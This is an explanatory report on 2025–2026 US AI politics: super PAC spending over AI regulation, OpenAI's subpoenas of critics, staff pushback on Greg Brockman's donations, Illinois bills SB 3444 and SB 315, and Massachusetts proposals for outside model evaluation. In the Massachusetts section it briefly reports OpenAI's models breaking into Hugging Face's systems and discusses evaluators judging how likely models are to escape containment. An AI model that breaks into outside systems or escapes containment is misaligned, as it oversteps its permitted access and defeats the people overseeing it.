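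The distinction between a personal and a company donation still has some value, because a company's gift commits the company, while Brockman could change his mind alone. He later cancelled a second payment of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Their objections suggest that they thought his donations reflected on the company.

Anyone who counts Brockman's money as OpenAI's should also count Amodei's personal $1 million as Anthropic's. Formally, neither company paid for the networks' campaign advertisements, since Anthropic's gifts could not be used for them.

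### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had written the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, the version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. From January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

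Anthropic took no official position on the stricter version of the RAISE Act, and Jack Clark worried publicly that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. When Hochul signed the final version, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it but repeated that they would prefer a federal law. Money from OpenAI's president later helped pay for a campaign against the act's author.

One explanation is that the campaign was about more than this law. An observer quoted by Michigan Public argued that one new member of Congress would have little influence on AI legislation, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. On that account, both networks could use Bores as an example. A loss might make other legislators hesitate to write AI bills, while a win would show them that a candidate could write one and still be elected.

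Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries.

Bores lost the June primary, finishing second to Micah Lasher. NDTV Profit suggested that his defeat may have been Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. The group did not celebrate, and a critic named Calvin took its silence as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The silence is weak evidence for that, because a group might also keep quiet about defeating a candidate whose views on AI were popular.

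The result did not give Leading the Future an ally. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and by October had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future also wants federal rules, but not aggressive ones. Because both leading candidates supported AI regulation, the primary was a poor test of whether Democratic voters wanted it. Bores thought the spending had raised the profile of the issue.

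### From October to the election results

Leading the Future reported no new donations from July through September. Conway's spokesman, Jay Carney, was quoted as saying that Conway regretted giving to the group. Hashim and Irwin of Transformer concluded that the super PAC was "in dire straits." That seems too strong for an organization with more than $20 million in the bank, but it was having trouble keeping donors.

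Hashim and Irwin blamed partisan moves that had alienated donors the group had courted in both parties. Conway is a major Democratic donor. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Filings published in December show that each also gave $2.5 million to Trump's super PAC late in the campaign, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). An investor who agreed with them about AI regulation might still not want to help Republicans.

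The group's spending also strayed from its purpose. In the autumn it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Most of its roughly $10 million in general-election spending went to races in safe seats. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future spent heavily on only one competitive race, in South Carolina, where American Mission and a related super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline," in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The dispute over data centers was separate from the one over frontier safety. Many voters were angry about data centers, and on the same day voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Graham's defeat may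 show that support for the AI industry had become a liability, but it is weak evidence of what voters thought about safety plans or compliance audits.

The networks' success rates are hard to compare. Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in uncalled races when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future chose many candidates who were almost certain to win. A very good year for Democrats also hurt the Republicans whom both networks supported. In Alabama, for example, Public First's network spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win his Republican primary, but he lost in November even though his district had been redrawn to favor his party.

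Two of the winning candidates Public First backed had written state AI laws. Rutinel defeated a sitting Republican in Colorado, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California after Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future plans to spend again in the 2028 elections and that Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC some OpenAI employees had donated to, has promised to oppose candidates backed by the AI industry.

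## OpenAI staff and their leaders' politics

OpenAI staff had publicly disagreed with the company's leaders well before some staff donated to Guardrails Alliance. Some employees signed the 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, and in October 2025 a senior employee criticized how OpenAI had treated nonprofits that backed SB 53 or questioned its corporate restructuring.

### The subpoenas

In early August 2025, while California legislators were debating SB 53, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI addressed one to the organization and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The Berkman Klein Center's speaker profile, *Nathan Calvin*, describes him as a central figure behind SB 53. He also led Encode's scrutiny of OpenAI's plan to move from nonprofit control to a for-profit structure.

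Calvin kept quiet about the subpoena until October 10, after Newsom had signed the bill, because he didn't want to distract from it. According to his account, which the newsletter writer thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted any documents about Elon Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications between the group and Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid to take over OpenAI. Calvin said there were no such documents.

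As part of its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In some of the subpoenas, it also asked who the groups' donors were. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether newly active critics were coordinating with Musk and who paid for their campaigns. But six of the seven had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief, according to a summary of the reporting in Particle.news' *OpenAI’s Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*.

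Kwon's explanation is reasonable for Encode, which had taken Musk's side in the case. It is harder to accept for the Midas Project, a watchdog that had also criticized Musk and had said that his management of xAI made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison." *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Tyler Johnston, the group's founder and only employee, learned of his subpoena on August 19 when his roommate texted that a man was at the door. Insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

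The recipients disagreed about OpenAI's motive. The Verge's *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate’s door* reported that Calvin accused the company of using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate supporters of a bill that would regulate it, and that he handed over none of the documents. Johnston thought the reason was OpenAI's restructuring, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to decide whether to approve it. The San Francisco Foundation, which had led a petition to California's attorney general, also suspected that OpenAI wanted to slow down legal challenges. The timing is consistent with both theories but doesn't prove either. Whatever the motive, a demand for donor lists and correspondence is a heavy burden for a group with one or three employees.

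Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin the same day in posts on X. Fortune reported in *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) that he was writing in a personal capacity. Achiam said he was possibly risking his whole career and that "this doesn't seem great." He warned against actions that would make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." The Decoder reported that he thought OpenAI had a legitimate reason to take part in debates over AI regulation, so his complaint was about the company's methods, not its position on SB 53. He kept a senior job at OpenAI, as chief futurist, but had left by September 2026.

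### The argument over Leading the Future

The next dispute was over Greg Brockman's support for Leading the Future. By February 2026, some employees who accepted that OpenAI had to deal with policymakers were uncomfortable with the size of his political donations, which they thought exceeded what its business interests required. Before 2025, his largest political donation had been $5,400, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* summarizes his defense of the donations to WIRED. He said he wanted to support politicians who backed AI despite its unpopularity, and he tied the donations to OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies." Asked about disagreement among staff, he said OpenAI had never had a complete consensus.

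Brockman's defense fits poorly with the company's position that the donations were personal. If he gave to advance OpenAI's mission, employees had some reason to think he was acting for the company.

In May, reports about the group's methods gave staff more to object to. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies working for Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate, were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. A week earlier, Johnston's Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the previous summer, had found Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. According to Obsolete, Leading the Future said it had dropped a vendor that had used the service without its knowledge.

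A single OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff had taken their concerns to Chris Lehane's global affairs team and, at a tense meeting in May, pressed him to clarify how the company was connected to the super PAC. The employee said staff were also unhappy with some of OpenAI's own lobbying, including its support for a liability shield in Illinois.

Lehane told reporters in those weeks that he had given advice when the group was starting, had no current role, and wanted to "let them be their own independent outside thing." He said he had advised Brockman on political spending only in a very general way. He also told one outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics."

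On June 1, Kwon previewed a blog post on OpenAI's political activity for employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages. In the post, OpenAI said it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations," and that no outside political group represented its views. It also condemned astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement.

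The post pleased some of the critics. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed it and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was glad to have something to show congressional staff. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" and then described what Leading the Future wanted, because OpenAI's executives funded it. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had argued that the super PAC and the company's policy team held opposite views on certain issues, which could be true even if congressional offices believed the two wanted the same things.

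The post left out Lehane's part in setting up the super PAC. People in AI policy circles also think he chose Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. In text messages in May, Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, had listed OpenAI among the four entities funding his project. He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say." OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money, and OpenAI added that the Brockmans had not given to Build American AI either. Leamer was most likely counting Brockman's gift to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, as OpenAI's. If so, he made the same assumption as the congressional offices, even though he worked inside the operation.

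Leamer's remark about funders having a say is harder to dismiss. That spring OpenAI endorsed a stricter Illinois bill, SB 315, and said that it, the RAISE Act and SB 53 could become the basis for federal law. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 as well, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its author, Alex Bores. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both bills. The endorsements are consistent with OpenAI having influence, but a super PAC that wanted to look less hostile to popular laws might have done the same without the company's advice.

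### Brockman's cancelled payment

Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first half. On about June 11, ten days after the blog post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more "at this time." He made no public announcement, and the New York Times revealed the message on September 30, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

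Hashim and Irwin attributed the decision to staff backlash. Brockman's message supports this, although he was writing to employees and had reason to emphasize their feelings. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had also told an interviewer in May that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions, so he had at least some doubts of his own.

The super PAC told the Times in February that it expected the second payment by the end of March, so the payment was already overdue when employees confronted Lehane in May. The discomfort staff had expressed by February might explain the delay, but so might Brockman's own doubts or something unrelated.

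People outside the company claimed some of the credit for the decision. Guardrails Alliance cited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said progressives had worked to make Leading the Future toxic and that "the pressure is working," according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Some customers had joined a campaign called QuitGPT, which urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over Brockman's support for Trump. Staff pressure is the best-documented cause of the decision, but probably not the only one.

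The cancelled payment of another $25 million would have added about a third to what Leading the Future had raised by late June. Brockman had already given the group $25 million, and he continued to face criticism for it. In late September, he and five other executives signed Trump's voluntary safety pact, which included a promise to work with independent auditors. Three weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) quoted Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, who accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" while funding a campaign against candidates who supported it. Brockman had written in 2025 that being pro-AI did not mean being against regulation.

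### What lab employees gave

Federal election filings show which side some employees supported with their own money. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, written for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) used filings from January 2025 to June 2026 to compare political donations by executives and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They included donations to Bores, Scott Wiener, and the super PACs on both sides.

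| Donors and recipients | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Dario Amodei: $1 million to Public First | Greg and Anna Brockman: $50 million, split between Leading the Future and Trump's MAGA Inc. |
| Employees, to super PACs | $2.2 million from five people to Public First; $790,000 from one person to Dream NYC, which backed Bores | $205,000 from two people to Guardrails Alliance; $200,000 from one person to Dream NYC |
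| Employees, to Bores's campaign | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 people |
| Employees, to Wiener's campaign | About $200,000 from 34 people | $93,000 from 17 people |

Mission Local concluded that Anthropic's executives and workers were "walking in lockstep," while OpenAI's workers had sided with Anthropic against their own president. The totals support this for the employees who donated. Anthropic employees gave about $3.4 million to the recipients in the table, all on the same side as Amodei. OpenAI employees gave just under $600,000, all on the opposite side from Brockman. The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future alone was more than 40 times the OpenAI employees' total.

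Sam Altman's political giving differed from Brockman's. Altman gave $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who introduced a bill on secure AI development, and OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000.

At Google DeepMind, employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races. Kate Woolverton, a software engineer, gave $250,000 of that to Public First in a single gift. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in July over the company's contract with the Pentagon, gave at least half of the $19,000 that DeepMind staff contributed to Wiener. He told Mission Local he worried that no law required labs to notify the federal government of cybersecurity incidents.

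Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that lab employees who donate have skills that are hard to replace and presumably feel secure in their jobs. This would help explain why they openly opposed their president, and why he might listen. It also suggests that the donors are unusual. In the table, six people gave nearly 90 percent of the Anthropic employees' money, and three people gave about 70 percent of the OpenAI employees' money. The OpenAI figures represent at most 36 people.

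The lack of employee donations to Leading the Future is weak evidence of what the rest of OpenAI's staff thought. Employees who agreed with Brockman had little reason to add $5,000 to his $25 million, while those who disagreed could fund the opposing side only by giving their own money.

The filings leave out other donors too. Campaigns generally don't have to name people who give $200 or less. At least three more OpenAI employees who supported Guardrails Alliance were due to appear only in later filings, according to WIRED. Their gifts were probably small, since the seven employees Fearn counted had given only slightly more than the two in Mission Local's analysis. Former employees aren't listed as OpenAI staff, including David Farhi, a research manager who left in 2025 and also donated.

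Nonprofits conceal the sources of much larger sums. Axios reported that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million in one quarter to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its affiliate that supports Democrats. That is more than twice the combined total that Mission Local traced to employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees of the labs may be among the donors to Public First Action and to Build American AI, which is on the opposing side.

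The filings record no donations from most OpenAI employees, though many of them may still have had opinions on regulation. Far more employees signed a 2026 petition called Pacing the Frontier than appear in the filings as donors. Korbak, Wang and Balesni put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

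## Illinois and the liability shield

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444. Its main clause was the liability shield that some OpenAI employees disliked. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic opposed it and backed SB 3261, a much stricter bill by another Democratic senator, Mary Edly-Allen. In May, Edly-Allen's bill returned in milder form as SB 315. Both companies endorsed it, and OpenAI disowned the shield.

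### What SB 3444 offered developers

SB 3444 covered any company that had trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The bill's full text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines this as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. Meeting either threshold was enough, whereas SB 1047 had required both. The bill had no revenue threshold to exempt small developers, but they hardly needed an exemption because it offered liability protection and imposed almost no duties.

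The bill's central clause provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it met certain conditions. A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself, with no meaningful human intervention, doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, listed weapon-making as a separate kind of critical harm. On that reading the shield would have covered small attacks too, but the text requires the casualties or damage as well.

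A developer qualified only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a summary of its risk assessments at release. The protocol had to cover topics such as testing, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the bill set no standard for how good it should be. A developer that later neglected its protocol, for example by not monitoring for misuse as promised, could have argued that it still qualified.

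Other clauses made the shield easier to get. A developer could skip the publications for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated. If it had a similar protocol, it could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. It could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework, so a lab that already complied with California's SB 53 could have claimed the Illinois shield without doing anything new. The whole act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

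SB 3444 made publishing a safety plan a condition of the liability shield, so a developer that published nothing would have faced ordinary liability law. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, described the plan as a requirement that the bill had no means of enforcing, although publishing one was, strictly, optional.

### Who could have sued

Suppose a man uses a frontier model to help make a chemical weapon and releases the weapon in a Chicago train station, killing or seriously injuring 120 people. The developer had published its safety protocol, followed it and reported its test results, but the tests missed an easy way around the model's refusals that a more careful company would have found.

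Under existing law, the survivors and the families of the dead could sue the developer for negligence. They might well lose, since they would have to prove that the developer's carelessness contributed to a crime someone else chose to commit. Under SB 3444 they would have had no case against the developer, because carelessness is neither intent nor recklessness. The clause was not limited to private lawsuits, so it would probably have stopped the state from recovering its costs too.

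The victims could still have sued the attacker, who could not pay them. They could also have sued a start-up whose app gave him access to the model, because the shield protected only companies that had trained a frontier model. It would have protected these large suppliers while leaving some of the small companies that investors want to protect from regulation open to lawsuits.

If the attack had hurt 60 people and done less than $1 billion of damage, all 60 could have sued the developer, so the company would have been safer from lawsuits after a larger attack than after a smaller one. If its managers had known about the weakness and released the model anyway, the 120 victims could have tried to prove recklessness, probably using the company's internal records. If 120 patients had died because doctors relied on a model's wrong dosing advice, the shield would not have applied, because no weapon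 was involved and the model did not act alone.

Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind doesn't usually matter in law when its activities are highly dangerous. She thought intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in return for very little. California's SB 53 strengthens his objection because it already required the largest developers to publish safety plans, the benefit that might have justified a shield.

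### The cases for and against

In public, OpenAI mostly argued for uniform rules. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for SB 3444 and against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements," according to Tolomia, who drew on Wired's reporting. A company spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Neither argument is a reason for victims to lose the right to sue.

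Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI," according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* The text fits that description, since its provisions on the EU code and federal agreements closely match what OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom for in its August 2025 letter about SB 53, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

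Anthropic publicly opposed SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency laws should hold companies accountable, "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." This overstated the bill's scope, since developers would have remained liable for smaller disasters and for reckless conduct. But the position was consistent with Anthropic's 2024 proposal that developers share liability for catastrophes.

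Anthropic preferred SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which went well beyond transparency. It required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to write a safety plan that, if it worked, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. They could not use or release a model that posed such a risk, and an outside auditor would check their compliance every year. Companies with popular chatbots that minors were likely to use had to publish plans for protecting minors and report any death or injury the chatbots caused.

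SB 3261 contains no clause making developers liable for serious harm to children, contrary to what Munis reported. The Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer and $50,000 from a chatbot provider, but families would have gained no new right to sue.

Anthropic's support for SB 3261 is a little surprising, because in 2024 it had objected to letting a state decide, before any harm occurred, whether a safety plan was adequate, and SB 3261 would have allowed this. Anthropic may have changed its mind as models improved, or it may have expected legislators to soften the bill, as they then did.

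### What survived in SB 315

Edly-Allen announced SB 315 on May 13. Its final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, kept the audits from SB 3261 but dropped the ban on risky releases and all the provisions on children.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations or $100 million in computing | Frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million, and large chatbot providers | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
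| Safety plan | Optional, but usually a condition of the shield | Required, and must be good enough to prevent unreasonable risk | Required; developer chooses the content |
| Release | No restriction | Prohibited if catastrophic risk is unreasonable | No prohibition based on risk |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a frontier developer | None specified | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
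| Victims' lawsuits | Blocked for critical harms if conditions are met | No new right to sue | No new right to sue; existing rights preserved |

In the train station case, SB 315 does not let the victims sue the developer merely for breaking the act. They can still sue it for negligence, as they could before, and an audit that found the developer had ignored its own plan might help them.

The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. The auditor's payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

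*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found that several labs make promises too vague for anyone to audit, such as a statement that they "may" seek outside expert input. SB 3261 would have required auditors to list the parts of a plan that were too unclear to judge, but SB 315 does not. SB 315 also gives the Attorney General a redacted copy of the audit report, while SB 3261 would have let the office inspect the full one.

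### Who supported SB 315

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that Anthropic was also among those who requested the late May amendments, along with the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for such laws. The amendments set qualifications for auditors, delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the act created no civil liability. Schweikert does not say who requested which change.

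The American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. Start-ups with revenue below $500 million don't need an audit. Kudon replied that $500 million would not seem like much money for long, and that companies adapting other firms' models might fall under the definition of a frontier developer. He has a point about the definition, which counts the computing used to train the original model as well as to change it later. But a small company that met the definition this way would mainly have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model.

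TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress all objected to the audits, mainly because auditors had no agreed standards to apply. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answered that the 2028 start date left time to develop them, and that checking a company against its own plan was a modest task. The second point is only partly reassuring, because a company with a weak plan can still pass.

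Accounts by Schweikert, Transformer and NYU Stern do not list Google or Meta among the bill's supporters or opponents. Both companies have been members of TechNet, but its objections do not reliably indicate any one member's position.

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it unanimously the following week. Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI endorsed the bill only after the House vote, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. SB 3444 never left committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). When Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, he blamed federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests," the Daily Herald reported, although two of the companies the law would regulate had asked for it.

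### Why OpenAI changed course

OpenAI denied that it had reversed itself on liability. In written testimony in mid-May, Niedermeyer said that the company did not support the safe harbor in SB 3444 and had backed the bill because it would help align state and national standards. Niedermeyer also said that OpenAI had been "silent" on the liability clause, which some people then took as an endorsement. This account is hard to accept because the clause was the bill's central provision. The safety plan and transparency report were only conditions for using it, so a company that disliked the clause would have had very little left to support.

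Bad publicity is the simplest explanation for the disavowal, which came about five weeks after the first reports of OpenAI's support provoked outrage. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time." Some of OpenAI's staff were unhappy too, and in the week of the disavowal the company was also distancing itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI lost little by giving up the shield, because SB 3444 had been stuck in committee since February and experts had told Munis that it was unlikely to pass. But OpenAI could have ended the embarrassment just by withdrawing its support for SB 3444. It also endorsed a bill with audits, which it had apparently never done before in any state.

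Perhaps OpenAI came to think audits were a good idea. A spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process, and that same week the company called for the federal government's AI testing center to develop auditing standards. It kept praising the audits after the bill became law, when it had less to gain. In an article in the Daily Herald, OpenAI presented them as more significant than the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI may have sincerely changed its mind, or it may have decided that audits would be a small burden.

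The third possibility is that OpenAI wanted one moderate state law for others to copy and cared less about which bill it was. This accounts for the most evidence, because OpenAI cited uniformity as its reason for backing both SB 3444 and SB 315. In July, Lehane (2026) called the process "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and described the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps toward "a common baseline." SB 315 suited that aim better than SB 3261, which would have let Illinois judge whether a release was too risky.

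The main problem with this explanation is the audit requirement. Neither California nor New York required audits, and Kudon complained that Illinois was breaking with a framework all three states were supposed to share. If OpenAI had wanted only uniformity, it would presumably have agreed with him. It may have expected audits to be required eventually and thought that checking whether a company follows its own plan was the mildest kind available. Transformer took the two labs' endorsements as a sign that the labs did not expect compliance to be onerous.

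OpenAI wanted a state bill mainly because it sought uniform rules, and it dropped the liability shield when it did largely in response to bad publicity.

Supporters of the bill disagreed about what a common baseline would lead to. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that modest standards might get "locked in as the long-term norm." Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project expected the opposite. He argued that each stronger state law gave safety advocates more to bargain with when Congress considered preemption. OpenAI later cited the Illinois law as a standard for other states, some of which were considering independent evaluation of the models themselves.

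## Massachusetts, California and outside evaluation of models

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the yearly compliance audit in Illinois's SB 315. Less than three weeks after Governor Pritzker signed it, the Massachusetts Senate voted for a stronger requirement that outsiders assess how dangerous the largest developers' models are at least every 120 days. Anthropic supported the idea, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. In September OpenAI and Anthropic again took the same side, on two California bills that regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one.

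### What the Massachusetts Senate passed

The evaluation rule is part of a $575.4 million economic development bill that also covers housing, electric scooters and cryptocurrency kiosks. The mid-July version required large frontier developers to write safety frameworks but left a commission to consider outside auditing, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Senator Michael Rush then proposed making outside review compulsory. Senators passed the bill just after midnight on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

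Rush's amendment, published as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require each large developer to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report would cover the developer's released models and any materially stronger ones it uses only internally. It would have to contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. California's SB 53, by contrast, keeps developers' assessments of their internal models confidential.

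Outside evaluators would then assess each type of catastrophic risk themselves. They would also judge whether the developer's report was complete and rigorous, and state whether they disagreed with it. They would assess how far the models could automate AI research, and whether this would make catastrophes more likely or harder to prevent. The developer would have to give them its most capable models and unredacted documents, and answer their questions. The evaluators would publish their findings within 30 days of delivering them, with limited redactions.

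A separate yearly compliance audit would closely resemble the Illinois one, including the rule that lets a developer stop auditors from taking notes, but would start in 2027 instead of 2028.

The state could not use the evaluators' findings to halt AI development, according to the Bloomberg story *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The amendment also attaches no penalty to a bad evaluation, which would matter mainly because customers, insurers, courts and legislators could read it.

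### One model over a year

Suppose a lab releases a model in February. In June it updates the model, making it much better at finding flaws in software. In August the lab's staff start using a stronger version, and in November it releases that version to the public. Evaluators examine the lab's models in January, May and September, and an auditor checks its compliance in December.

If the lab's framework promised a hacking test before every major update and the lab skipped the one in June, the auditor should discover this in December. By then customers have had the update for six months and the lab has released the next one. The auditor would have nothing to report if the framework had never promised a hacking test.

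The evaluators examine the February model in May. In September they can test both the June update and the stronger version that only staff have used. If they deliver their findings promptly, the public can read them in October, a month before the stronger version goes on sale. A single evaluation in December would come a month after that release.

The Massachusetts schedule still has gaps because it sets evaluations by date rather than by release. No outsider has to assess the February model until it has been on the market for three months. A lab could release a much stronger model the day after an evaluation and wait almost four months for the next one. If the rule instead required an evaluation whenever a model's capabilities changed materially, that model would be evaluated sooner, and a lab that had released nothing new would not need an evaluation. But the lab would probably be the one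 to decide which changes were material.

The 120-day limit suggests three evaluations a year, but the developer must also engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. If it published reports only every 180 days, it would need about four evaluations a year to meet both deadlines. Publishing reports every 120 days would reduce that to three.

### The companies' arguments

Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." The company wants states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard, Ryan reported. Concern about rogue AI agents had also grown since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The best argument for Anthropic's position is that a developer can pass a compliance audit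 with a weak plan. In OpenAI's case, an evaluator would assess how likely such models were to get out, rather than whether the company had followed its plan for containing them, as a compliance auditor would.

Massachusetts would leave the judgment to private evaluators, with no fine attached. Anthropic could therefore support the provision while keeping most of its 2024 objection to safety standards set by a state agency.

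OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the risks legislators fear. Rush's amendment does not require labs to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would be indirect. For example, the specialists who prepare a release might be busy answering evaluators' questions. A lab might also hold a model back to avoid a damaging public report, but many supporters of the provision would welcome that delay. OpenAI's objection would be much stronger against a law that required approval before release.

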